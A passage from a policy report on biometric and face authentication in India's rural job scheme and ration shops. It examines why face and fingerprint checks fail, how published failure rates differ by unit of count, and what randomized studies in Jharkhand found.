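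Accounts differ on when the daily matching began. LibTech India described it in November 2025. The Telugu daily Andhrajyothy (2026) dates face authentication at worksites to March 2026. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026) reports that officials added face verification to e-KYC only in early 2026. A staggered rollout would explain most of these differences. In any case, workers were failing face checks before the new law took effect on 1 July 2026.

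It is also unclear whether a worker's face has to match once or twice a day. Under MGNREGA the mate took one photograph at the start of the day and one at the end, and a circular of 8 July 2025 made full wages depend on uploading both, according to The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay*. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that the app would not record attendance if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing, and that many users deleted and reinstalled the app to get around this. LibTech India refers to the matching of "daily attendance photos", which suggests two matches. Two matches a day therefore seem likely, but PIB, in its official answers on the new law, promises attendance by face authentication without giving a number.

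The number of checks a day matters a good deal to the worker. Suppose she has a 5% chance of failing any one check, even after retries. Over a six-day week, her chance of at least one failure is 26% with one check a day and 46% with two. These figures hold only if failures are independent, whereas in practice the same few workers would account for most of them.

### Light, dirt, cloth and cameras

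Light at most worksites is plentiful but uneven. A phone camera generally sets one exposure for the whole picture. If the sun is behind the worker, the camera darkens the image to compensate for the bright sky, and her face becomes a silhouette. At midday her brow casts a shadow over her eyes, one of the most useful parts of the face for matching. Under a tree, patches of sun and shade create edges on her face that aren't part of her features. The mate can avoid much of this by moving her into even shade and turning her towards the open sky, but only if the mate knows to do this and has time to do it for 50 people.

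NMC's *Face AEBAS User Manual*, which covers a similar government attendance system for medical college staff, calls for good light on the face and a background free of other people and objects. The phone needs a version of Android above 9, at least 4 GB of memory and a camera of at least 5 megapixels. A college can provide a blank wall and a decent phone, but at a worksite such as a half-dug pond, the background is usually full of other workers.

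Sweat makes the forehead and nose reflect the sun, and the shiny patches come out white in the photo, with no detail. Dust and dried cement change the skin's tone and hide its texture. A dusty or greasy lens lowers the contrast of every photo, so one dirty phone can cause failures across a whole worksite.

The LibTech researchers describe an Adivasi (indigenous) worker in Telangana whose attendance check kept failing although he was present. The app accepted him after he put talcum powder on his face. Powder reduces shine and lightens the face in a dark picture, so it could well have helped. But he may have passed because the light had changed or because he tried again, and nobody ran a comparison to find out.

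Workers cover their heads against the heat, women often with the end of a sari and men with a cotton towel. The cloth can hide the forehead, ears or jaw, and it shades the rest of the face. A scarf worn against dust also hides the mouth and nose. Removing these coverings for the camera solves the technical problem, but asking women to do so may be unwelcome in villages where married women veil in front of men.

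Cheap phones make these problems worse. Their small sensors collect little light, which makes the image grainy, and the phone's processing removes some facial detail along with the grain. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, so a slight movement of the mate's hand blurs the picture. At arm's length or closer, the nose looks larger and the ears smaller than they do from two metres away, and the reference photograph may have been taken from a different distance.

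Faces also change as weight loss hollows the cheeks and missing teeth alter the mouth and jaw. Activists in Rajasthan told the Pulitzer Center that the faces of many old people no longer matched their Aadhaar photographs. One of them, Dali Devi, wondered whether the cause was a ten-year-old picture or drooping eyelids. Before India introduced face scans for people collecting food from childcare centres, workers' unions warned that the scans would fail women whose faces change with pregnancy, illness or age, according to another Pulitzer Center report. These accounts come from people who deal with failed checks every day, but they don't show how much each change lowers the score. Good software can match faces after several years of ageing when both photographs are clear, so an old reference photograph probably does the most harm when the new picture is also poor.

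A weak signal can look like a failed match, because in both cases the mate taps the screen and no attendance appears. LibTech researchers report in The Wire that about 30 workers waited for five hours at a worksite in Raichur district, Karnataka, where the app recorded only one of them in nearly 45 minutes of trying. Because the app failed to record almost everyone at once, the most likely explanation is a network, server or app fault, though harsh light or a bad lens could also affect everyone.

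### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

The best-known tests of face recognition come from NIST. Its 2019 study of demographic differences tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False non-match rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, and the choice of algorithm mattered more than anything about the person. In police mugshots, women and younger people often had higher rates, with many exceptions. In the lower-quality photographs that officers took at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates, especially older people. Differences between groups were usually less than threefold, and the most accurate algorithms had few false non-matches for anyone.

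The leading algorithms have become much more accurate since then, so those rates are out of date. They also would not transfer to Indian worksites, because mugshots and border photographs are mostly taken indoors by people whose job is to take them. Each vendor's result applies only to that vendor's algorithm, and UIDAI uses its own proprietary one. Training data may add to the gap. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, points out that models learn less accurate representations of groups that appear too rarely in the training photographs.

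An attendance system can also fail workers when its matcher is accurate, because laboratory tests of matching usually start with stored photographs, while a worker has to get through every step. Suppose the phone finds her face 98% of the time, the liveness check passes her 95% of the time, and the matcher then accepts 99% of genuine pictures. Her chance of getting through all three steps is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%. The developer could truthfully advertise a 1% false non-match rate even though about eight in every 100 workers failed to register on a given attempt.

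Only a large enough field trial would reveal this. Rajasthan officials told the Pulitzer Center that they had tried their face-authentication app for pensioners on 15 to 20 people in Jaipur before the rollout. The city has more than 600,000 pensioners. If the app failed one person in ten, a trial of 20 people would have had a 12% chance of showing no failures, and a trial of 15 a 21% chance.

### The version of October 2026

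The rural development ministry changed the app again on 23 October 2026, mainly to stop fraud. In a press release published in Odisha Diary as *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026), the ministry calls the new version "security-focused" and says it had technical support from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, an engineering university, and other agencies. According to Jagran, the update added security checks on the phone, AI-based face verification, liveness detection, and measures against cloning and tampering.

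Andhrajyothy reported that officials had found fake attendance continuing after face authentication began, partly because people were photographing a picture of the worker instead of her live face. A blink test should stop that, but a video of someone blinking can defeat it. The Ministry of Rural Development had told Parliament in August 2025 that NMMS already had an "eye blink" feature, but the LibTech researchers' field observations suggest that the app accepted video recordings of absent workers.

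To catch a video, the software has to look for signs of a screen or a print, such as unnatural reflections, a flat surface or missing fine detail. Checks on the phone can help by detecting an altered app that feeds in a recording instead of the live camera image. But some real faces resemble fakes, as some worn fingers do. A dusty face photographed through a dirty lens also lacks fine detail, and sweat produces odd reflections. A stricter liveness check will therefore probably reject more genuine workers unless the developers have tested it on pictures from worksites. The launch reports give no figure for these rejections. In 2025 UIDAI invited proposals for tools to detect deepfakes, masks and other spoofs "across demographics, devices, and environments", according to Digital India's *UIDAI Seeks Real-Time or Near Real-Time Attack Detection Solutions to Defeat Deepfakes*.

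Offline recording helps where there is no signal, but a phone can match faces offline only if it holds both the matching software and the workers' reference data. Otherwise it can only store the picture, and the comparison waits until the mate uploads it. A worker would then do a full day's work before anyone knew whether her face had matched, too late to retake the picture in the shade. It is unclear from the launch reports whether NMMS matches faces on the phone or after upload.

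The new version's exemption for older and disabled workers also covers technical faults, according to Andhrajyothy. This could protect many of the people for whom face matching works worst, if mates know about the exemption and can apply it on the spot. Under the earlier rules, an official of the block, an administrative unit above the village, had to approve exemptions when attendance could not be uploaded. The newspaper also reports that payments for the whole piece of work are held after a fake entry, so one suspicious photograph might delay the wages of everyone on the same job.

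Workers may get the new version later than its launch date. Four days after the launch, Nai Dunia reported that it would reach the state of Chhattisgarh "soon".

### Are faces better than fingerprints?

Supporters of face authentication have good arguments. It needs only a phone, while fingerprint readers have to be bought, maintained and replaced. It works for people whose fingers are worn, bent or missing. It also avoids the trade in copied fingerprints. An official at Rajasthan's state data centre told the Pulitzer Center that fingerprint cloning had become "rampant, even at rural sites". India's home ministry attributed 11% of the 1.13 million cyber financial fraud cases in 2023 to AePS, the system for withdrawing cash from village agents.

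Agencies have adopted face authentication quickly. Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* reports 193.6 million face authentications in July 2025, more than three times the 57.7 million of a year earlier and 22% more than in June. By December 2025, a senior official was claiming that nearly 99% of applications in social benefit transfers used biometric authentication, and that most of these relied on the face. High usage doesn't show that the technology works well, since many people have no other way to get a benefit and a person who fails may try several times.

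UIDAI has also argued that face authentication is more accurate than fingerprints or irises, but the lead it reported is small. According to the Pulitzer Center, a report by UIDAI and MicroSave Consulting put accuracy at 84% for faces and 81% for both fingerprints and irises. If "accuracy" means the share of attempts that succeed, 16 in every 100 face attempts still failed.

In Rajasthan, by contrast, face matching succeeded less often than fingerprint matching. The Pulitzer Center obtained figures for January to April 2025 from the state's social justice department, which runs pensions and scholarships. Face requests succeeded 69.11% of the time and fingerprint requests 76.27%. On one day in early May, 52% of face attempts succeeded (390 of 747), compared with about 79% of fingerprint attempts.

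These figures don't prove that face matching is worse than fingerprint matching. Officials in Rajasthan offer the face check to people whose fingerprints have failed, so it probably handles older people and harder cases. The rates also count requests rather than people. If 69 people pass on the first attempt and eight others make 31 failed attempts between them, the success rate is 69%, but about 90% of the people passed. Officials acknowledged that residents often needed several attempts. Still, the records don't support the idea that switching to faces solves the problem of failed matches.

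Faces also have two drawbacks that fingers do not. If one finger fails, the operator can try another, but a worker has only one face. Faces are also public, so anyone at the worksite can photograph a colleague. Face systems therefore rely heavily on liveness checks, which cause further rejections. It would be best for workers to have both methods available and use whichever one works. A mate with only a phone can't offer a fingerprint check, so saving money on fingerprint readers leaves workers without a second method.

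The Rajasthan figures come from a different app, so they aren't error rates for NMMS, and many of the people were pensioners whose faces were compared with old Aadhaar photographs. The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament that 95% of attendance went through NMMS, but it didn't give a false non-match rate. A worker whom the app rejects, and whom nobody marks present by other means, doesn't appear in the attendance total, so the figure could still be 95% even if the app rejected a fifth of the people at a worksite.

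The numbers from worksites are rougher. The LibTech researchers cite accounts from Markapuram district in Andhra Pradesh, where about 30–40% of workers could not get their attendance properly registered even after e-KYC. The figure is worrying, but the accounts don't separate failed matches from network and app faults, and a district that makes the news is probably not typical. Without a proper count, no one can show whether the ministry's threshold is reasonable or how many of the lost days better matching would save. A useful trial would have an independent observer note who is present at a sample of worksites, then compare that list with the app's records, including the reason logged for each failure.

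## How often does authentication fail, and why do the published rates disagree?

Published failure rates for Aadhaar authentication range from about 0.5% to 49%. Most of the spread comes from the unit of measurement, which may be attempts, people, households or, in one case, kilograms of grain. Most of the widely quoted figures date from 2016 to 2018, before face authentication became common and UIDAI added its newer spoof checks. They are useful as history but don't give the failure rate that workers face in 2026.

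### Attempts and people

Suppose 100 workers go to a cash agent. Ninety-five match at the first attempt, and the other five try three times each and fail every time. That makes 110 attempts, of which 15 fail, so the failure rate per attempt is 13.6%, but only 5% of the workers go home without money. An official and an activist could therefore correctly quote different failure rates for the same events if one counted attempts and the other counted people.

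The attempt rate alone doesn't show how many people repeatedly fail. If every attempt had an independent 13.6% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.136³, or about 0.25%. That would affect one worker in 400, compared with one in 20 when the same five people account for all the failures.

More generally, suppose a share x of people always fail and make k attempts each, while everyone else passes on the first attempt. The failure rate per attempt is then kx / (1 + (k − 1)x). This rate rises with the number of retries, even though the share of people who fail stays the same. If the five workers make six attempts each, it rises from 13.6% to 24%.

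Real failures seem to cluster, as they did in UIDAI's field trials. LibTech India's *Length of the Last Mile* (2020) surveyed 1,947 job-scheme workers between September and November 2018, in one block in Andhra Pradesh, one in Rajasthan and two in Jharkhand. Of the 713 who used cash agents, 286 (40%) reported at least one biometric failure in their last five transactions, and about 7% said all five had failed. If every transaction had the same independent chance of failing, the 40% would imply a failure rate of about 9.7% per transaction, and only about one person in 116,000 would have all five fail.

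The 7% may be a share of only those users who had had a failure, rather than of all users. The report breaks down failures in Andhra Pradesh for "92 CSP/BC users" (users of cash agents), but 127 people there used agents, and only 92 of them had had a failure. If the 7% was calculated the same way, it amounts to about 20 of the 713 users, or just under 3%. That is still thousands of times more than chance would produce.

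The 40% average also covers places with very different rates, from 72% in the Andhra Pradesh block to 35% in Jharkhand and 30% in Rajasthan. Many of the Andhra Pradesh answers were missing, and the researchers estimated them statistically. Without that block, the overall figure falls to 33%. The researchers chose the blocks deliberately rather than at random, though they thought the results were probably typical of each state.

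LibTech India also cites a different survey, in ten districts of Jharkhand, which found that 13% of 401 users had to make another visit because of biometric problems and about 37% because the network or the electricity was down. Both groups wasted a trip, but better fingerprint matching would have helped only the smaller one.

### Telangana's 36%

The best-known figure for wages comes from the state of Telangana. Using data from the state government's website, Kapoor, Nair and Roche (2017), in *Aadhaar fails MGNREGS test in Telangana*, reported that 36% of Aadhaar-based transactions in the rural job scheme failed between January and early April 2017. The rate had been 34% in the previous quarter, and in Adilabad district it reached 46%.

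Kapoor and colleagues reported that biometric mismatch was the main reason for the failures, which means there may have been others. HuffPost India's retelling attributed the whole 36% to mismatch. A senior official in the rural development ministry blamed "human error in several blocks". That could explain a high failure rate in one district, but it is a weak explanation for the failure of a third of a state's transactions over two successive quarters.

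The figure counts transactions, so it doesn't mean that 36% of workers went unpaid. By the formula above, the people who failed would have made up about 16% of workers if they had tried three times each, and about 10% if they had tried five times each. These are only illustrations, because Telangana didn't publish the number of people.

A later figure from the same state does count people. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, reports that the search for a pensioner's best finger had failed for 9% of beneficiaries as of March 2021. The two figures can't confirm each other, because pensioners tend to be older than workers and the figures are four years apart, but they are closer than they look.

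### What UIDAI told the Supreme Court

UIDAI gave unusually detailed national figures in March 2018, when the Supreme Court of India was hearing a challenge to Aadhaar. Its written answer appears in *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018). Of the 616.4 million people who had used a fingerprint to authenticate, 37.0 million (6.00%) had failed. Of the 10.9 million who had used an iris scan, 927,132 (8.54%) had failed.

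These figures count people, identified by unique Aadhaar numbers. Firstpost's *On Day 23 of the Aadhaar case* mistakenly reported them as failed "transactions", which changes their meaning. UIDAI left a larger ambiguity, because it did not say whether the 37 million people counted as fingerprint failures had failed at least once or had never matched. It added that a failure did not mean exclusion, since every agency had to offer another way to prove identity.

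In a slide from the same presentation, UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told the judges that biometric authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time in 2018, down from 96.4% in 2013, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. The 12% failure rate counts transactions and the 6% rate counts people, so both can be correct. If those who failed made a little over two attempts each and everyone else made one, 6% of people would produce 12% of the attempts. The comparison is inexact because the 6% also covers private services.

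Pandey's own record illustrates the difference between the share of attempts that fail and the share of people Aadhaar shuts out. The Quint's *UIDAI CEO Tries to Authenticate His Aadhaar, 19% of Attempts Fail* found that five of his 26 attempts had failed, including the only one that used biometrics.

Telecom companies reported a success rate of 97%. A commentator in ThePrint argued from the gap between 97% and 88% that poor implementation by some state agencies was to blame, not the biometric technology. That may be partly right, because better readers and trained operators do reduce failures. But people buying a SIM card are probably younger than people collecting a pension, and fewer of them do manual work, so the same reader would reject a larger share of the pensioners.

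The government gave Parliament a third set of numbers in July 2018. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) lists the share of biometric transactions that matched in each year: 93.8% in 2013, 95.0% in 2014, 90.9% in 2015, 91.1% in 2016, 94.5% in 2017 and 93.5% in the first three months of 2018. A 2012 pilot had put accuracy at 98% for fingerprints and 99% for irises.

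The dip in 2015 and 2016 coincides with the spread of fingerprint checks in ration shops, and the recovery in 2017 coincides with the government's push to link mobile numbers to Aadhaar. A change in who was using the system could therefore explain much of the dip and recovery, even if each person's fingerprints matched as well as before. The ministry offered no explanation.

The ministry objected to the word "failure". It argued that a "No" from UIDAI's server may mean that the system caught an impostor, that someone typed the wrong Aadhaar number, or that the person placed the finger badly. This is a fair point, because a log of rejections mixes false non-matches with correct rejections. But the ministry had no breakdown of the causes, so the 6.5% of transactions that did not match in early 2018 can't serve as evidence of fraud either.

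### How a share of grain became a failure rate

The Indian finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2016-17* gave authentication failure rates of 49% for Jharkhand, 37% for Rajasthan, 6% for Gujarat and 5% for Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh. The survey's footnote leads to a single 2016 Scroll.in article by Anumeha Yadav, in which each number measures something different. People have quoted the four together ever since as if they were comparable.

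In that article, the Jharkhand figure of 49% was the share of people who *got* their grain in July and August 2016, not the share whose authentication failed. According to an earlier Scroll.in report, the economist Jean Drèze had analysed government data for Ranchi, one district of Jharkhand, and found that cardholders received 49% of the grain due to them. The share of grain received in one district was therefore misreported first as a share of people and then as a failure rate for the whole state. Even the missing 51% would not be a failure rate for fingerprints, since some cardholders had no Aadhaar number and others had data entry errors in their records.

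In Rajasthan, officials counted 6.35 million fingerprint transactions in August 2016 among 9.97 million eligible families. That leaves about 36% of families without one, though Scroll.in reported 37%. Some of these families may not have gone to the shop that month, and others received their grain through a paper register, which the state still allowed. Scroll.in also reported that a few months earlier the state had served only 45% of beneficiaries by fingerprint, while a UIDAI official put the share whose fingerprints did not match at 10–15%. Much of the gap between that estimate and the 55% not served by fingerprint came from districts that did not yet have the machines, which reached every district only in April.

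The two low figures are officials' statements. Gujarat's food secretary said that failures had fallen from 20% to about 6%. However, *Gujarat matches the fingerprints of the poor before giving them food* (Yadav, 2016) cites state data showing that fingerprint checks failed for 2.46 million of the 8.37 million ration cards used in October 2016, or 29%. These checks relied on an older state database, not Aadhaar, so the secretary may have been describing a different system. A project official said that 15–20% of all transactions failed solely because fingerprints did not match, and that the problem grew in winter, when skin is rough and dry.

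The article, citing a food department official, gives a failure rate of "up to 5%" for Andhra Pradesh as a whole, while the UIDAI official quoted earlier that year put it at 12%. The *Economic Survey* reported the 5% figure for a single district.

### Counts from ration shops

Later studies of ration data found much lower rates. The Indian School of Business study *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* examined 3.77 million ration cards with authentication attempts between 1 and 16 December 2017. Authentication failed for 94,030 of them, or 2.5%, and biometric mismatch accounted for about 92% of the failures. Two districts had rates above 5%.

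*Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) found that 1.3% of active cards failed in March 2018. Fingerprints failed 0.5% of the time and irises 2%. One-time codes sent to a phone, often the suggested fallback, failed 18% of the time.

Andhra Pradesh's ration shops have a 2.5% failure rate, while 72% of LibTech's respondents in the state reported a failure at the cash agent's. The first figure is based on cards across the state over sixteen days, and the second on people in one block over five transactions. Some of the gap may also come from the missing answers. But at a ration shop another family member can try, an option that a worker at the cash agent's counter doesn't have.

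A still narrower measure is the share of people who end up without the benefit. A survey by the research group IDinsight found that Aadhaar-related problems denied rations to 0.8% of beneficiaries in rural Andhra Pradesh, 2.2% in Rajasthan and 0.8% in West Bengal, according to Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar*. Together, that is about 2 million people a month. Other causes, such as shops without stock, kept more people from their rations than Aadhaar did.

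Many people have technical problems and still get their food. Counterview's *Aadhaar authentication* (2017) describes a survey of 80 households in Hyderabad. Of these, 53 reported technical problems and 50 received their full rations at the correct price, so at least 23 households were in both groups.

Deb and colleagues, whose test of manual workers' fingerprints was described earlier, mention a survey with a much higher failure rate. In that survey, 50,151 of 85,589 beneficiaries (59%) at 125 shops could not get their rations because of false rejections. Deb and colleagues do not give the state or explain how the surveyors chose people. If the surveyors sought out families who had missed their rations, the rate would not be a reliable estimate for ordinary customers. It is best left out of comparisons until someone traces the survey's method.

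| Programme and date | Rate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheme, Telangana, January–April 2017 | 36% | Failed transactions | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Job scheme, four blocks, 2018 | 40% | Cash-agent users with a failure in their last five transactions | LibTech India |
| All fingerprint users, to March 2018 | 6% | People who failed (once or always is unclear) | Supreme Court of India |
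| Government services, 2018 | 12% | Failed authentications | The Quint |
| Rations, Rajasthan, August 2016 | 37% | Families without a fingerprint transaction | Scroll.in |
| Rations, Gujarat, October 2016 | 29% | Cards that failed, on a pre-Aadhaar system | Yadav |
| Rations, Andhra Pradesh, December 2017 | 2.5% | Cards that failed in 16 days | ISB |
| Rations, three states, 2017–18 | 0.8–2.2% | People who missed rations for Aadhaar-related reasons | Moneylife |
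| Pensions, Telangana, March 2021 | 9% | Pensioners for whom best-finger detection failed | CAG |

### The newest official figures

The government has disclosed more about the size of the system than about its failures. UIDAI now handles around 100 million authentications a day and is preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). At the current volume, each percentage point of failure means about a million failed attempts a day. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a March statement on reducing authentication problems, gives a running total of more than 170 billion authentications.

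In July 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard that high failure rates could exclude people from welfare, Biometric Update reported. The committee asked UIDAI for a scientific review of its central database, according to Joy's *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach*. A month later an MP asked whether anyone had surveyed how often schemes turned away genuine beneficiaries because of biometric problems. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), lists training, device updates and other ways to prove identity, but mentions no survey and gives no rate.

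A figure of "over eighteen per cent" for mismatches also appears in the parliamentary record, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure of Biometric Authentication*. It comes from an MP's question, so it isn't an official estimate. In reply, the minister blames worn fingerprints, badly placed fingers and network errors.

UIDAI was reluctant to release failure counts even when it could produce them. Pandey said in a March 2016 interview that UIDAI tried to monitor the failure rate. When a Scroll.in reporter then filed information requests, UIDAI disclosed that it had received 3.31 billion authentication requests between September 2012 and October 2016, but said the number it had turned down was "not readily available". Less than two years later, the ministry gave Parliament yearly match rates for the same period. The national auditor, CAG, also found in its audit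 of UIDAI for 2014–15 to 2018–19 that the agency had no system for analysing the causes of authentication errors.

In Rajasthan's pension and scholarship figures from early 2025, about 24% of fingerprint requests and 31% of face requests failed. These appear to be the most recent official counts with a clear denominator. They give rates per request in one state, and no comparable rate exists for attendance in the job scheme.

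### Why ration figures understate the risk to wages

Most of the good data are about food rations and don't apply directly to wages. Any registered member of a family can usually collect its rations. Scroll.in reported that children in Ranchi missed school to give their fingerprints when the adults' did not work. At a worksite, however, only the worker herself can prove that she is there.

Suppose a fingerprint reader never recognises one adult in ten, and each family has three registered adults. If unreadable fingerprints occurred at random, all three adults would fail in only one family in a thousand. A ration shop that accepts a fingerprint from any one of them would report a failure rate of 0.1%, while 10% of the same adults could not prove their attendance at work by fingerprint. In practice, whole families would fail more often than one in a thousand, since people who live together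 often do the same rough work.

A family also loses its advantage when officials have linked only one member to the ration card. In one Gujarat family of seven that Yadav visited, only the son could collect rations. His 78-year-old mother's fingerprints were too faint for the dealer to link her.

Rations also come once a month, and a family can return on another day. If a man has a 50% chance of failing on each visit and can make four visits, he misses the month's grain about 6% of the time. A worker with the same chance of failing who is checked once each morning would lose half her workdays, unless someone recorded her attendance another way.

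Even a low daily failure rate can make at least one rejection likely over a working year. If a worker has a 1% chance of rejection each day and works all 125 days of her household's guarantee, she has about a 71.5% chance of being rejected at least once (1 − 0.99¹²⁵). With two independent checks a day, each with the same risk, that chance rises to about 92%.

Those percentages again assume that failures are random. If 100 workers each have 125 days of work, a 1% loss is 125 of 12,500 days. If the rejections fall at random, about 71 workers lose a day or two each. If they all fall on one person, 99 workers lose none and one earns nothing all year. The ministry's daily failure rate is 1% in both cases. Retries and exceptions would save some of the days in the first case, but only an exception would help in the second.

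### What the logs miss

Logs can include failed attempts that are not false non-matches, such as those by impostors and people who gave the wrong number. They also leave out many workers the system has failed, and these omissions probably matter more for manual workers because their authentication fails repeatedly.

The recorded success rate rises when people whose fingerprints keep failing stop trying. A woman whose fingerprint has failed four times may send her son to the bank, borrow money or give up on the scheme. Drèze writes in the foreword to LibTech India's report that rural workers in Jharkhand often ask what the point of working is without proper payment. They meant payment problems of all kinds, not just biometric ones, but anyone who gives up because of them also drops out of the authentication log.

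UIDAI can count only the authentication requests that reach its server. If the reader can't capture a fingerprint, or the phone has no signal, the attempt may go uncounted. A cash agent who knows that a customer's fingerprints don't work may send her away without trying. She will seldom have proof of the visit, since nearly three quarters of LibTech's respondents said they got no receipt for a failed transaction.

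Some workarounds can be counted as successful authentications. In Telangana, village officials authenticated with their own fingerprints so that the 9% of pensioners in the CAG report could be paid. This was humane, but a count of successful matches would include the official's match and leave out the pensioner's failure. When a paper register is used instead, the person gets the benefit but the biometric log has no record of it.

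Failure rates leave out people whom officials have already deleted. In the example of 100 workers at the cash agent's, if officials removed the five who always fail from the rolls, the failure rate would drop from 13.6% to zero, although no finger would match any better. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (2026), a parliamentary committee reported that officials had removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 and counted this as better targeting. Many of those cards were no doubt duplicates or belonged to people who had died, but anyone removed by mistake is also missing from later failure rates. In the job scheme, LibTech India (2025) concluded that many deletions in Andhra Pradesh during the e-KYC drive were procedural and not based on a finding that the worker was ineligible.

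UIDAI told the Supreme Court of India that it could not give failure rates by state because it does not track where authentications take place. This protects people's privacy, but it also means that even a tenfold difference in workers' failure rates between two districts would not be visible in UIDAI's central records.

### What an adequate count would record

The rural development ministry is better placed than UIDAI to measure this, because it already knows who works at each site and when. For every attempt, NMMS could store a code for the worker, the time, the site, the phone model and the software version. It should also store the point at which the attempt stopped: no face found, liveness check failed, no connection, or a score below the threshold. The phone would have to save this record and upload it later, or network failures would not be recorded.

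Linking attempts by worker and by day would let the ministry count four attempts by one woman on one morning as a single episode, which ends with a match, an exception or a lost day. The ministry could then publish the share of attempts that fail, the share of worker-days that go unrecorded, and the number of workers who lose, say, five or more days in a month. The last figure would show how concentrated the failures are among particular workers. Breaking the rates down by age, sex and type of work would show which groups are most affected, and checking the wage list later would show whether the people who got an exception were paid.

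App records still can't show who was there, so the ministry also needs the independent observers suggested earlier for testing face matching. They could confirm each worker's identity with people who know her, which would separate false non-matches from impostors. They would need to observe about 9,500 randomly chosen workers on one day each to measure a daily rejection rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Following 95 workers for 100 days would give as many checks but far less information, since the same few people would produce most of the rejections. Choosing whole worksites instead of individual workers would require a larger sample, because everyone at a site shares the same phone and signal.

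The observers should also draw a second sample from the worker lists of a year or two earlier and visit the people who no longer appear. Some will have moved, died or found better work, but others may have stopped coming because the machine did not recognise them, and logs of current attempts do not include them.

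## What happens to benefits when biometric checks are introduced?

To learn how much fraud a biometric check prevents, and how many people miss a benefit because of it, researchers need to compare places that have the check with similar places that don't. A failure rate measures neither. The same three economists have run two large experiments of this kind in India. In Jharkhand, fingerprint checks at ration shops made food harder to collect, and leakage did not fall until the state changed how it supplied the shops. In Andhra Pradesh, however, a new system of fingerprint cards and village pay agents got more money to job-scheme workers and got it to them sooner.

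### Fingerprints at the ration shop

When Jharkhand's government began putting fingerprint machines in ration shops in August 2016, it agreed to let a lottery decide which areas would get them first. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used that lottery to measure the machines' effects in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, and their 2020 working paper of the same title gives the details.

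The lottery covered 132 blocks in ten districts. Of these, 87 received the machines first, and the other 45 mostly went without them until April and May 2017. The researchers interviewed about 3,800 households, a sample that represents 15.1 million ration recipients. They visited these households up to four times and compared the answers with government records of the grain sent to each shop.

At the shop, the dealer typed in the ration card number, and the machine listed the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. One of them then scanned a finger. After three failed scans, the customer could ask for a one-time code by text message. Six months into the rollout, 91% of households in the early areas said their shop was using the machine.

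In areas that did not yet have the machines, the government sent shops subsidised goods worth 579 rupees per ration card each month, but households received only 463 rupees' worth, a leakage of 20%. At most 3% of the cards belonged to beneficiaries who did not exist. Most of the loss came from real households that got nothing in a given month, which an identity check could do little to prevent. Almost all of the households that never collected said they wanted the food.

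Authentication alone did not reduce leakage. Estimated leakage rose by 14 rupees per card, which is within the range of chance. The average household received about as much food as before, but trips that ended without a purchase doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 a month, or about one more wasted trip every eight months. The cost of collecting rations, including time, rose by 7 rupees a month from a base of 41. The machines cost the government another 6 rupees per card.

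The average obscures the households that lost their entire benefit. The share of households receiving nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which Muralidharan and colleagues convert to nearly 300,000 people across the areas that had the machines. Given the margin of error on the 2.4 points, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than 600,000 people.

The losses were clearest among the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card when the study began. These households tended to be poorer and less educated than the others. Their chance of getting nothing rose by ten percentage points, and the value of the food they received fell by 49 rupees a month, or about an eighth. Until a number was linked to the card, the machine listed nobody whose fingerprint it could check, so these losses did not come from failed fingerprint matches.

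These data don't show that worn fingerprints excluded nobody. Among households with a linked number, the estimated chance of getting nothing also rose, by 2.3 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues correctly treat this as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their standard error is also compatible with an increase of about five points. The experiment also provides little evidence of how many individual labourers the fingerprint reader rejected, because another registered member of a linked household could often scan a finger instead.

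### When the shops had to account for old stock

Authentication was supposed to be the first of two steps. Before the machines were introduced, the state sent every shop enough grain each month for all its cardholders, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out the month before. The machines gave the state a record of sales. In July 2017 it began the second step, called reconciliation, and subtracted the grain each dealer should still have in stock from the next delivery.

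In March 2017, dealers in the early areas reported 18% lower profits than dealers elsewhere, and thought the bribe needed to obtain a shop licence would fall by 72%. Only about a third of the dealers answered the question about bribes, but their answers suggest that they expected to have less grain to steal.

The state calculated what each dealer owed from the first day his machine was used. A dealer who had received 100 sacks a month and recorded sales of 85 would, after eight months, owe the state 120 sacks. The state would send him nothing and expect him to serve his customers from this surplus. If he had already sold it on the black market, or it had rotted, his customers would get nothing.

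Areas that had used the machines for eleven months had larger paper stocks than areas that had used them for two (7,715 kg per shop on average, against 3,346 kg). They also suffered more, as the working paper's figures show:

| Change after reconciliation began | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value sent to shops, first month (rupees per card) | 182 | 92 |
| Part of that fall borne by cardholders | 34% | 22% |
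| Average monthly fall over four months (rupees per card) | 86 | 46 |
| Part of that fall borne by cardholders | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in the share of cardholders who got nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

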